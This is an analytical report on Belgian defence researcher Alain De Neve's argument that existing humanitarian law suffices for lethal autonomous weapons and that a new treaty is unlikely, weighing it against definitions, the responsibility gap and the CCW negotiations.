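# Alain De Neve on lethal autonomous weapons systems and their regulation

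## Who Alain De Neve is and what the dispute is about

Alain De Neve is a Belgian defence researcher who thinks international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does not need to be rewritten for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS; in French, SALA). Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. He thinks a special treaty on them would be useless, and that states are unlikely to produce one under present conditions.

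Many people disagree. Campaigners call the weapons "killer robots" and want a ban. The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have both called for a legally binding instrument by 2026, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a briefing by Schelstraete, a Belgian foreign ministry official.

De Neve works at the Centre for Security and Defence Studies, part of Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence. He trained as a political scientist and has an advanced degree in international relations from the Catholic University of Louvain. The institute's official profile of him, *Alain De Neve*, lists drones and military robotics among his fields, along with weapons of mass destruction, the militarisation of space and the legal and ethical problems of artificial intelligence (AI). He is not a lawyer, which matters because half of his position is a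 legal claim.

De Neve does not speak for the Belgian government. *Les organisations de défense face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle* (De Neve, 2021), which examined how AI would affect armed forces, carried a notice that the views were his own and not necessarily those of the institute, the Belgian military or the government. His position on LAWS does differ from that of the government, which backs new rules.

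### The slides and the interview

Most of the evidence for his position comes from two documents. The older one is a set of slides with notes for a talk, dated 13 December 2018, the year of a Belgian parliamentary resolution on killer robots. The slides show which questions he thought worth raising at the time, but the page for concluding remarks is blank, so they don't show how he concluded the talk.

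The other document, an interview, is much richer. It is the first of seven video-call interviews used in Quoibion (2025), *La place des intelligences artificielles, en tant que technologies duales*, a master's thesis at Liège on AI in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. It took place on 21 May 2025, and the transcript runs to twenty pages. Quoibion gave her interviewees pseudonyms, and this one appears only as "A.DN". This report attributes the interview to De Neve because the interviewee has the same post at the same centre and accepts as his own a 2011 article in the journal *Pyramides* that the thesis's bibliography lists under De Neve's name. The description of the interviewee's expertise also matches the institute's profile of De Neve almost word for word.

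It is a transcript of speech, which Quoibion produced with transcription software and then corrected by hand, but she missed many errors. The SALT nuclear treaties appear as "Accords soldes", roughly "clearance-sale accords". In a passage that matters for his argument, De Neve says that no soldier would abandon his weapon to "KingFab", and it is unclear who or what this refers to. Arguments that run over a page can still be followed despite such errors, but single words are not reliable enough to base a conclusion on.

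Quoibion also did not put a treaty supporter's objections to De Neve in the interview. She asked "why?" in the right places, but her hypotheses concerned AI as a source of military power and the influence of technology companies, and only about four of the twenty pages deal with the law.

De Neve is more open to new rules in his signed work than in his interview with Quoibion, where he dismissed the idea of fundamentally revising international law as a "faux débat" (a false debate). *Guerre, paix et algorithmes* (De Neve, 2025), an article on AI and nuclear deterrence in the Belgian military review, came out within weeks of the interview. In its conclusion, he calls it imperative to rethink control mechanisms, military doctrines and "nos cadres juridiques internationaux" (our international legal frameworks). He also wants Belgium to press for an international code of conduct on AI in nuclear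 command, modelled on the work already begun for LAWS. In the abstract of his 2021 study, he had also called for new norms and regulatory frameworks suited to AI.

Some of these differences can be reconciled, because a code of conduct is different from a treaty and a nuclear command system is different from a drone. But the passage about legal frameworks concerns military AI in general, and it comes just after a list of problems that includes letting a machine decide to kill. He therefore gave the harder version of his view aloud, to a student, and has been more careful in print.

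### Weapons, loops and laws

States have never agreed on a definition of LAWS. The usual starting point is the ICRC's definition, a system that can select and engage targets without human intervention after its activation. Cottier (2022) begins from it in *L'Émergence des systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (SALA)*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. Naessens (2025), an air force officer on Belgium's negotiating team in Geneva, also quotes it in *Les armes autonomes et les défis de leur régulation*. He distinguishes LAWS from weapons such as close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles. Read literally, though, the ICRC's wording seems to cover these guns, because they pick their targets and fire on their own once a crew switches them on.

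Negotiators have the same trouble with single words. Schelstraete notes that they are discussing whether a weapon must identify *and* select *and* engage targets by itself to count. Requiring all three would narrow the class, excluding, for example, a drone that chooses among targets a person has already identified.

People worry about autonomy in a weapon's *critical functions*, which are finding, identifying, tracking, selecting and attacking a target. The Croix-Rouge de Belgique (2021) uses the term only for selection and attack. Under either definition, autonomy in the weapon's other functions is outside the dispute. In an interview from *Le Monde* that Amnesty International (2026) republished, the speaker welcomes software that improves a weapon's piloting or terrain analysis, since this can make civilians safer, but draws the moral line at letting software fire the weapon.

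People usually describe a person's part in those functions in terms of a "loop". A loitering munition is a weapon that circles over an area until a target appears and then dives on it. Suppose an army sends one out to look for tanks.

- With a human *in* the loop, the munition sends back a picture and waits. It dives only if an operator approves that attack.
- With a human *on* the loop, it signals that it is about to dive. The operator can stop it, and if the operator does nothing, it attacks.
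- With the human *out of* the loop, it finds a tank and dives, and the operator learns of it afterwards, if at all.

If the enemy jams the radio link, a munition that needs human approval to attack becomes useless, while one that attacks unless a human vetoes it will operate without human control. The exception is a munition designed to break off when the link fails. Jamming is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy, so this is not an unusual case. It is therefore odd that De Neve, writing on nuclear weapons, treats "human-in-the-loop ou human-on-the-loop" as a single principle for states to reaffirm, because a launch that needs someone's consent is very different from one that someone has to prevent.

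*Meaningful human control* is the demand that people understand and influence a weapon's critical functions enough to answer for its use. Having a person in the loop is not sufficient, because an operator who approves a new target every twenty seconds may control almost nothing. For that reason, the debate keeps extending to decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or actions to people who formally decide. These systems are not LAWS, but they can come close when a tired officer simply clicks "yes".

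Naessens writes that Belgium, France and Germany insist on meaningful human control, that the United States and Russia prefer something more flexible, and that states remain deeply divided over when and at what level a person should exercise that control. The phrase now circulating in the talks, "context-appropriate human control and judgement", allows all sides a little more flexibility.

International humanitarian law does not mention any of these terms. It has three rules that bear on every attack, whatever the weapon:

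- *Distinction*: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- *Proportionality*: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precaution*: they must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less harmful means, or calling the attack off.

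For the tank-hunting munition, distinction is partly a recognition problem, and software may get good at recognising tanks. Proportionality is harder because recognising the tank isn't enough. If it is parked beside a block of flats, somebody has to weigh the danger to the people inside against the value of destroying the tank. If nobody is watching at that moment, that judgement has to be made before launch, based on what the commander knows then. A large part of the legal dispute is about whether that is good enough.

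Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges each state party to examine, long before any attack, whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In Belgium, a standing commission does this and advises the chief of defence. People who think existing law is enough rely heavily on the Article 36 review, but Naessens raises two weaknesses. The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan are not party to the protocol. The review also covers the weapon as it is at the time, and a system that goes on learning may behave differently a year later.

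The dispute is taking place within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention has five protocols on particular weapons, including one that forbids blinding lasers. A LAWS protocol would be the sixth. According to Righetti (2018), the member states agreed in 2013 to hold informal talks every year, and in December 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. Since 2023 the GGE's task has been to draft elements of an "instrument", without prejudging whether it will be a treaty or something less binding. The GGE must do so by consensus, so a single delegation can block agreement.

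### A ban, two tiers, or the law as it stands

The case against LAWS is partly about responsibility, since it is unclear whom a court would try when a machine makes a mistake, and partly about strategy. Schelstraete lists the fears that governments will go to war more readily if machines do the fighting, that fights between machines will escalate faster than people can follow, and that the weapons will reach armed groups. Under the heading "The beauty of LAWS", he also gives the arguments in their favour, which are that machines do not take revenge or get tired, that modern combat may be too fast for people, and that an autonomous weapon keeps working when the enemy jams its link. How much weight someone gives each argument tends to determine which of the three proposed policies they favour.

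In September 2018 the European Parliament called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument banning LAWS, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Debate on killer robots* (2019). The best-known advocate of a ban is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to GRIP (2020), a note from a Brussels peace research institute, the campaign proposes to ban only fully autonomous weapons and to require meaningful human control over all other systems that select and engage targets.

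That is already close to the *two-tier approach*, which Belgium supports and which would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. Its effect depends almost entirely on which weapons are banned. The version before the GGE would ban LAWS that inherently cannot comply with humanitarian law. A sceptic can reply that such weapons are already unlawful, so the ban would change nothing. Other versions are stronger. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those designed to target people. Cottier's committee wants universal recognition that a weapon which selects and kills without any meaningful human control can never comply with the law, which would make a vague test fairly definite.

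According to Naessens, Russia holds that states should answer for their autonomous weapons under existing humanitarian law, and it opposes any significant further restriction. The Belgian magazine Le Vif (2021) reported that the first Trump administration similarly considered a ban treaty premature and humanitarian law sufficient.

In the interview De Neve also takes this side, but for a different reason than Russia. Russia favours deploying autonomous weapons on a massive scale and does not want a treaty to prevent it. De Neve expects that no army will knowingly field a weapon it no longer controls, so a treaty would have little to forbid. His argument is more a prediction about how armies will behave than an interpretation of the law, and it is only as sound as his definition of an autonomous weapon.

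## What he counts as an autonomous weapon, and who controls it

In his December 2018 slides, De Neve defined an autonomous system as a machine that, once activated, performs tasks without human intervention by interacting with its environment. His wording is very close to that of *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

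This definition is very broad. It does not mention weapons, targets or killing, so a robot vacuum cleaner meets it. Arguably a landmine does too. Boulanin and Verbruggen use the mine to illustrate the simplest kind of control system, which follows a fixed rule. The mine detonates if the weight on it falls between two values.

De Neve added that autonomy is relative to the task and the surroundings. Engineers find it easier to make a machine steer itself through the air than through a city, because the air contains few obstacles and a city is full of people who behave unpredictably. Target recognition software has existed since the 1970s, but Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that its performance still dropped rapidly in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. A munition that hunts tanks might therefore work without human help in a desert but fail in a town.

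He also listed four components of an autonomous system, which again match the Stockholm study. In the tank-hunting munition they would be:

- *Sensors*, such as a camera or a radar, which collect data about the ground below.
- *Hardware and software that interpret the data*, for instance by comparing the camera's picture with stored patterns, and turn the result into a plan.
- *Communications and interfaces*, through which the munition exchanges information with an operator or with other machines.
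- *Effectors*, the parts that act on the world, which here are the wings, the motor and the warhead.

The list isn't enough to determine who is in control. Two munitions could have the same parts, including the radio link, and differ only in whether the software requires an operator's approval before the dive.

De Neve then sorted autonomous systems into three families. Some of these machines are unarmed, most likely because he was cataloguing autonomy in military equipment generally, as Boulanin and Verbruggen did. They included unarmed robots because they thought it more useful to ask which functions a machine performs alone than whether the whole machine is "autonomous". An unarmed robot that can navigate and recognise people also has much of what an armed one would need. But it is not a LAWS, so a list that includes it doesn't separate LAWS from other autonomous systems.

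### Who decides, weapon by weapon

His armed examples are more useful, because in each of them people make a different share of the decisions.

The air defence systems are Phalanx, Iron Dome and the S-400. Phalanx is a close-in weapon system for ships that, in automatic mode, searches, tracks, classifies an approaching object as a threat and fires. The crew has a few seconds at most to stop it. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where incoming rockets will land and ignores those heading for empty ground, but an operator normally approves the launch of an interceptor. Russia's S-400 also automates much of the detection and tracking, but a crew controls firing. Its targets include crewed aircraft, so its mistakes are more likely than Iron Dome's to kill someone.

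According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, most existing weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves are defensive, like these. They operate under human supervision and are meant to fire by themselves only when an attack leaves a human too little time to respond.

The SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II are South Korean sentry guns that target people. Both can detect and follow an intruder without human help. In normal use an operator decides whether to shoot, though reports have long conflicted on whether the SGR-A1 can also fire automatically. The manufacturer of the Super aEgis II first built it to fire automatically, but customers asked for a safeguard, so it added a lock that an operator has to release. Their request supports De Neve's view that armies don't want to lose control of their weapons. However, the operator's role then depends on a setting that a later owner could change.

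With a precision-guided munition, a person chooses the target and the weapon calculates how to reach it. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of Meteor, a European air-to-air missile. Its software finds the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a predetermined aircraft, then tracks the aircraft until the missile can strike.

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on the signals of enemy radars. People decide where it flies, for how long, and what type of target it looks for, but they don't choose the particular radar or approve the dive at it. In his slides, De Neve labelled Harpy "total autonomy". In 2017, loitering weapons were the only offensive weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of that could find and attack targets by themselves, and many loitering weapons could not.

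The ICRC's definition divides these examples differently, because it depends only on whether a weapon both selects and attacks its targets without human intervention. Harpy meets the definition, and so does Phalanx in automatic mode, because it can fire without any action by the crew, even though they can stop it. Meteor flies autonomously but does not meet the definition, because a person has selected its target. A sentry gun meets it only if someone has removed the lock that requires an operator to fire the gun.

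The ICRC's definition is clearly better than De Neve's for an argument about law or ethics. De Neve describes a technical property that many harmless machines share, so his definition does not single out the weapons people are worried about. It was still a reasonable way to begin a talk on technology.

### Weapons that "do not exist"

By 2025, De Neve was defining autonomous weapons much more narrowly. In the interview with Quoibion, he said autonomous weapons systems as people currently imagine them "n'existent pas" (do not exist). He also said there is no essential difference between a drone and a cruise missile. His example was Storm Shadow, a missile Ukraine has received from its allies. It can abort its mission and crash in a deserted area if the conditions for a successful strike no longer hold. In his view, a cruise missile is therefore already an autonomous weapon in a sense, and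 drones do not need their own treaty.

He is right about remotely piloted drones. A person chooses the target for both the drone and the Storm Shadow missile, and the missile probably does more by itself once launched. The comparison doesn't work for Harpy, though. Storm Shadow's software can call off an attack on a target that somebody chose, and doing so wrongly wastes a missile. Harpy's software starts attacks on targets that nobody individually chose, so its mistakes destroy the wrong thing. De Neve drew a conclusion about autonomous weapons in general from an example in which the machine's discretion can only reduce the harm.

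It is also hard to see how a weapon with "total autonomy" could belong to a class that does not exist. In his 2018 slides, De Neve plainly thought that Harpy was real, and he doubted that weapons of its type could comply with humanitarian law.

His 2021 study suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. He wrote there that "perfectly" autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and that "autonomy" in this debate mostly meant automatic functions under human supervision. A perfectly autonomous weapon, as he described it, could set or change its own objectives without human approval and free itself from the rules people gave it. He joked that if LAWS really could ignore human rules, the negotiators would have to invite a representative of the LAWS community to the table. He thought such a weapon would have no military use.

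By this standard Harpy is not perfectly autonomous, because it can't decide to hunt anything but radars. It does perform the whole attack alone, which would explain the 2018 label. That label would then describe how much of the attack the weapon carries out, while the 2025 claim would be about whether a weapon can act outside its instructions.

| Example | De Neve's 2018 definition | ICRC definition | "Perfect" autonomy |
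|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed robot that navigates by itself | Yes | No | No |
| Storm Shadow or Meteor, sent at a chosen target | Yes, in flight | No | No |
| Iron Dome or S-400, with a crew approving each launch | Yes, in tracking | No | No |
| Sentry gun, with an operator firing | Yes, in detection | No | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No |

De Neve's definition leaves the last column without any weapons, and other definitions have the same effect. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote a 2017 British definition under which an autonomous weapon must be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". In its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), the French Comité d'éthique de la défense also treats LAWS as different in nature from lethal weapons that merely include some autonomy.

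This reading makes De Neve consistent, or nearly so. In 2021 he also wrote that the decision to fire belongs to a human operator and could not be entrusted to the weapon. That is true of Harpy only if launching it counts as the decision to fire, even though the launch happens several hours before the explosion and perhaps a hundred kilometres from it.

The reading also makes his claim much less important. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was concerned with robots that select targets and deliver force without any human input. Harpy does that once it is in the air. Showing that no weapon can rebel against its instructions does not answer people who object to weapons that follow their instructions with nobody watching. De Neve's definition matches Boulanin and Verbruggen's, but he did not take their 2017 advice to diplomats to stop concentrating on "full"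 autonomy and study how autonomy changes human control.

### Would an army give up control?

De Neve told Quoibion that it would be "totalement impossible" for an army to give up control of a weapon, partly because doing so goes against how soldiers think and partly because human officials would still have to answer for any accident.

De Neve's best evidence comes from his 2025 article on nuclear deterrence, which draws on the French researcher Benjamin Hautecouverture. Hautecouverture found that armed forces exploring automation in this field had generally been hesitant, and that they regularly went back to human control and added further checks when they ran into technical limits. Writing about weapons in general, Boulanin and Verbruggen similarly reported that military personnel often distrust autonomous systems and that some see them as a threat to their professional ethos.

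But the same study found strong reasons for armies to want autonomy, including speed, endurance and savings on staff. De Neve calls it unimaginable that an army would do without control, but his own work also contains evidence against this. His 2021 study described two schools of thought in the Chinese military, one of which favoured eventually removing people from operations altogether. It also mentioned a ground vehicle by the Russian company Kalashnikov that could reportedly identify and attack targets by itself. Neither example proves that an army will do without control.

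In the interview, Quoibion asked De Neve whether an arms race could push states into using AI systems and lethal autonomous weapons that weren't ready. "Inévitablement, ça va avoir lieu," he replied (inevitably, that will happen), adding that the only question was when. Her question covered both AI systems and weapons, and he may have been thinking mainly of AI software. Still, users can't rely on the behaviour of a weapon that isn't ready, and an army that fields one may wrongly believe it is in control. De Neve's prediction doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what armies will knowingly accept.

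De Neve does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" in either the slides or the interview, but his discussion of the Soviet system Perimetr indicates how he might answer the demand for it. Perimetr, which dates from 1985, was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership. Its sensors measured blast, radiation, seismic shocks and radio silence, and it could launch missiles automatically if no human signal interrupted it. De Neve still refuses to call this complete automation, because most sources agree that a human operator had to activate the system first.

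If that is enough for control, Harpy is also under human control, because people decide to launch it, choose the area and the type of target, and answer for the result. De Neve's implicit reply to the campaigners is probably that human control exists as long as a person starts the weapon and sets its limits.

A few pages later in the same article, however, he praises a different kind of control. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and declined to confirm it. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. De Neve takes this as proof that human judgement is irreplaceable. But Petrov exercised his judgement between the detection and the response, a stage at which Harpy has no human involvement, and a person who had only switched the system on that morning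 would not have helped.

One could defend having two standards because destroying the wrong radar is not comparable to starting a nuclear war, but De Neve does not make that argument. His article also adds a condition that applies to much more than nuclear weapons. Discussing software that helps to identify, designate or even neutralise a threat, he writes that the AI systems that perform best also tend to be the hardest to interpret, and so escape "toute forme de contrôle humain véritablement éclairé" (any form of truly informed human control). This makes control depend on understanding as well as authority, which is the closest he comes to the campaigners' idea.

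If the condition of understanding is applied to his own examples, Harpy, the weapon with "total autonomy", may be better controlled than a newer system that needs an operator's approval each time. Harpy reacts to a radar signal, and a commander can understand that rule well enough to foresee most of what the munition will do. The newer system might recognise vehicles from images, using patterns that its designers can't explain. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which image-recognition software labelled a lion as a library after a change too small for the human eye to notice. An operator who sees only the label has little basis for deciding whether to approve an attack.

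### Soldiers steered by software

De Neve does not expect machines to replace soldiers. He told Quoibion that people had repeatedly predicted this since 1945, first about nuclear bombers and then about missiles, and had been wrong each time. Armies need people to occupy territory, and he thinks that sending robots to occupy Iraq in 2003 would have made no political sense. Armies also can't count on having enough machines or being able to maintain them. He allows one exception, a nuclear exchange, in which even the people involved would behave almost mechanically.

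He instead expects software to increasingly steer the soldiers. They will act on information from systems that push them towards one action rather than another, and whose reasoning they don't necessarily understand. He said mildly that this "could prove problematic", but it is probably the most serious danger he identified in the interview.

The war in Ukraine gives his prediction some support. Russian forces regularly jam the signals of Ukrainian drones, and De Neve described a Ukrainian AI system that responds by changing the radio frequency in real time, both on the drone and at the pilot's transmitter. An army could instead let a jammed drone finish the attack alone, but here the Ukrainians used AI to keep the pilot connected, as he would expect of an army that wants to stay in control.

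Other projects point towards more independent machines. *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (de Roucy Rochegonde, 2026) reports that Russia is testing its Marker combat robots in Ukraine and that the French army is due to receive the first results of the Pendragon project from the summer of 2027. This evidence suggests that armies are preparing for weapons that choose their own targets, a possibility De Neve describes as remote. It doesn't refute him, because a test of a combat robot doesn't show that anyone has let it choose its own targets.

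Gaza is a harder case for him, because the software there is a decision-support system and people formally approve the strikes. De Neve called the Israeli systems "accumulateurs d'objectifs" (accumulators of targets). From what he had read and heard, they could identify potential threats fairly clearly, but they essentially piled up proposals for soldiers to process. He was not sure that AI added any real value.

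Whether it adds value depends on what the army wants from it. His doubt may be justified if the army wants to choose targets more accurately, and Quoibion replied that the harm to civilians had been considerable. If the army wants more targets, accumulating them is the added value. Quoibion made this point in her next interview, telling an official from the foreign ministry's arms control directorate that AI had allowed Israel to strike faster and on a larger scale. The official answered, as a personal opinion, that technology that improves targeting also improves it for those who want to hit civilians.

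The philosopher Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre, who works on military ethics at Namur, thinks the sheer number of targets undermines human judgement. In an interview with Legros (2026), in *L'usage d'armes létales pilotées par l'IA*, she argued that people have little time to tell civilians from soldiers when there are so many targets, as in Gaza and Iran. She cited the bombing of a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. She did not show that software had selected the school, and her account is an ethicist's assessment of the news rather than evidence from inside a command post. Establishing how much control officers really had would require records of how long they spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

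She also referred to reports by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, whose intelligence sources said the army had fixed in advance a ratio of civilian deaths it would accept. If this is accurate, people did decide what was proportionate, but only once, and then applied that decision to many different strikes. This is the same kind of control as launching a Harpy, in that a person sets the limits beforehand and nobody weighs the particular case again.

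Ruffo de Calabre concludes that a final veto is not enough when the targeting process is already far advanced. People need to check the data earlier, and they need training in the algorithms so that they can spot mistakes. De Neve's written recommendations are partly similar. In his article on deterrence, he proposed that Belgium help develop European standards for the explainability and robustness of military AI, including targeting software.

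## Why he thinks existing law is enough and a treaty unlikely

De Neve's legal argument, as he gave it to Quoibion, starts from the state and has four steps:

1. A state chooses the weapons it fights with, and by using them it takes on responsibility for them.
2. If one of them causes an incident, the state answers for it. People inside the state then settle who gave up control or took the wrong decision.
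3. The principles of the law of war therefore apply to every weapon that exists today, including any that contain AI.
4. Rewriting the law is unnecessary. It is also dangerous, because nobody knows what the talks would produce, and states would have to start again at every technological break.

He called ethical and moral objections "toute autre chose" (something else entirely) and said that whether anyone can actually prosecute a state that breaks the law is "encore un autre débat" (yet another debate).

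Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps in principle. At the GGE's first meeting, in November 2017, states concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. The disagreement is over De Neve's next claim, that existing law is enough. A general law can apply and still need more specific rules alongside it, just as most countries have speed limits even though laws against dangerous driving already cover every car.

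His fourth step is weaker. The treaty under discussion would be a new protocol to the CCW and would leave the Geneva Conventions unchanged. States designed the CCW to let them add rules on one kind of weapon at a time. They adopted three protocols with the convention in 1980 and have added only two since. De Neve's concern about the unknown result is reasonable, though. If a protocol described the required human control loosely, an army could cite it to defend an attack that the older rules might have forbidden.

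De Neve also remarks in the 2018 slides that some Harpy-type munitions offer no guarantee of respecting humanitarian law. Harpy attacks a radar without anyone checking what is beside it. The remark is compatible with his legal argument, because a weapon without that guarantee may already be unlawful, at least near civilians. But somebody has to apply the law, and Israel, which makes Harpy, is not party to the protocol that requires an Article 36 review. De Neve would call that a problem of enforcement, but much of the case for a treaty is about enforcement, so he does not answer the treaty's supporters by setting it aside. They want a rule specific enough that an army, a court or another government can tell when someone has broken it.

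### The responsibility gap

Suppose an army launches a munition that recognises vehicles from images, and the software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and the munition destroys it. The commander followed the manual and had no reason to expect the mistake. The engineers trained the software on thousands of pictures, and no engineer wrote an instruction to attack buses. The officials who reviewed the weapon saw good test results.

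A court generally has to establish intent to convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, and nobody here intended to hit a bus. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases like this, where a machine does something for which a human attacker might have stood trial, but no person is sufficiently at fault to be tried for it.

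This is the most serious objection to De Neve's argument, because he assumes in his second step that an inquiry will find somebody responsible. It has also worried governments for years. According to a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog about the GGE's 2018 report, some of the group feared weapons operating beyond a commander's reach, and so beyond criminal or administrative accountability. The post called humanitarian law a "robust and coherent system", which is closer to De Neve's view, although the ICRC wants a treaty.

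De Neve could answer that the gap exists only in criminal law. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, including launching a munition. If the attack broke the law, the state may owe compensation even if nobody goes to prison. He could add that the problem is older than autonomous weapons. Pilots acting on bad intelligence have bombed hospitals and wedding parties, usually without any court convicting them.

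De Neve's best defence of existing law is in the interview, where he describes an inquiry that would look for whoever gave up control. Launching a weapon one does not understand would then itself be the fault. This would close much of the gap in accountability, provided that some rule makes giving up control an offence. Humanitarian law has no explicit rule of this kind. The duty of precaution comes closest, but governments disagree about how much human control it demands. A treaty requiring meaningful human control could supply the missing rule, so his defence is also a fairly good argument for adding to existing law.

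The gap also matters for his prediction that armies will keep control, which he makes partly because officials would have to answer for an accident. If a commander, a contractor and a review board share the blame for the bus, each has less to fear.

### Why he expects no agreement

When Quoibion asked why more than ten years of discussion had produced so little, De Neve first pointed to the collapse of arms control in general. States used to inspect each other's arsenals and exchange information about them. They have since withdrawn from some treaties, let others fall into disuse and stopped following verification procedures. The United States and Russia, for example, abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. De Neve thinks states now rely simply on a balance of forces, and he sees no reason why they would make a special effort for autonomous weapons.

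He also thinks the technology is too immature for anyone to know exactly what they would be regulating. This is hard to reconcile with his legal argument, since no one can know that present law will suffice for weapons they cannot yet describe. He avoids a contradiction by limiting the legal claim to weapons that exist today. But many supporters of a treaty are worried about later weapons, and he gives them little reason to think present law will be enough for those.

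Finally, AI has not yet caused a near-disaster. De Neve says states concluded the SALT and START treaties because nuclear weapons had brought everyone close to catastrophe, and because everyone knew the weapons worked. That is broadly right about nuclear weapons, but states banned biological weapons in 1972 without a comparable scare. Autonomous weapons may never cause one, at least outside nuclear command. Their mistakes would more likely kill dozens of people at a time, in wars that are already killing many others. If states need a shared scare to reach agreement, waiting for the technology to mature may not bring agreement any closer.

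De Neve left out of this answer how useful the weapons are, although he had covered that in 2018. His slides gave six military reasons for wanting autonomy:

- *Speed*: a machine can react to an incoming missile before a crew has understood the warning.
- *Agility*: an aircraft with no pilot on board can make turns that a human body would not survive.
- *Precision*: software can correct a weapon's aim continuously until it hits.
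- *Endurance*: a machine can watch the same road all night without getting tired.
- *Range*: a weapon that needs no radio link can operate where the link does not reach.
- *Mass*: if every drone needs a pilot, an army can fly only as many drones as it has pilots.

These advantages better explain who opposes a treaty than the technology's immaturity does. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules in November 2026, while big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. If uncertainty about the technology were the main obstacle, we would expect the states that know least about it to hesitate most.

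### An arms race among cautious armies

De Neve thinks the world has been in a permanent arms race since 1945, but that two things about it are new. Private companies now develop many of the systems, often for civilian purposes, and armies adopt them afterwards. China has also caught up with the older powers in several fields, and South Korea, Taiwan and others have joined the race. Governments are trying to regain the initiative with public money. De Neve had assessed some bids for the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, and said every programme tried to use AI somewhere.

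All this makes a treaty harder to verify, though De Neve did not make this point himself. Inspectors can't count copies of a targeting program the way they count missile silos, especially if a company wrote the program for another purpose.

He thinks the race will inevitably bring unready systems into use. If those systems include weapons as well as software, this weakens the part of his case that rests on military caution. A general may dislike a weapon he cannot supervise and still field it because he expects the enemy to field a faster one. Two armies might each prefer that both require an operator's approval for every attack, but if neither trusts the other to keep that requirement, both will drop it to avoid being the only side waiting for approval.

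Armies could therefore adopt these weapons even if De Neve is right about how soldiers think. The usual remedy for this kind of problem is an agreement, which lets each side keep the restraint it already prefers, as long as each can check on the other. De Neve could reply that checking is hopeless, because whether a weapon waits for approval may depend on a software setting that an army could change overnight. That is a better argument against a treaty than his claim that no army would want such a weapon.

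### Lasers and landmines

When Quoibion suggested that the law tends to react to weapons after the event, De Neve raised blinding lasers as a counterexample. In 1995 states added a protocol to the CCW that forbids laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. He said the lasers had been tested but never used on a battlefield, and he granted that the ban was preventive law. But he added that a state that wanted to use such a weapon would do so anyway, since states can undo or ignore any law they have made.

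As evidence, he cited the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which he said more and more states were questioning. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have since left the convention because they fear Russia.

However, De Neve relies on humanitarian law, which also consists largely of treaties that states can leave or ignore. If that possibility makes a new treaty useless, it makes the existing ones useless too.

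The two cases do support a more modest claim, that a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be weakest among the states most likely to fight a major war. Few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, and that ban has largely held. Mines are cheap and help a small army defend a long border, so some governments left the ban once an invasion seemed possible. Judging by De Neve's own list of advantages, autonomy is more like mines than blinding lasers. It is also a feature that many kinds of weapon can have, which makes it harder to ban than a single device. A treaty could still restrain other states, as the Ottawa Convention restrains the more than 150 states still in it.

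### The Geneva record

In May 2025, De Neve said it was an illusion to think that states could now do concrete work on special rules for military AI. He felt sorry for his colleagues at the foreign ministry, who discuss this at length every year.

The record up to then mostly supported his view. Informal talks began in 2014 and states created the GGE in 2016, but its main achievement was a set of 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In them, states repeated that humanitarian law applies and that people remain responsible, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the options discussed in later sessions ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures, the option De Neve prefers.

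The work became more concrete after the GGE received its mandate in 2023 to draft elements of an instrument. The Dutch chair turned the discussion into a single draft and revised it from session to session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a LAWS as one or more weapons and other components that work as a single system and can find, choose and attack a target with nobody intervening. According to Schelstraete, the draft as it stood in 2025 also followed the two-tier approach and covered risk-reducing measures, humanitarian law and accountability.

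The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The GGE discussed the draft again in March 2026, and its chair later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). The AFP report *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text defining LAWS, agreed by 128 countries.

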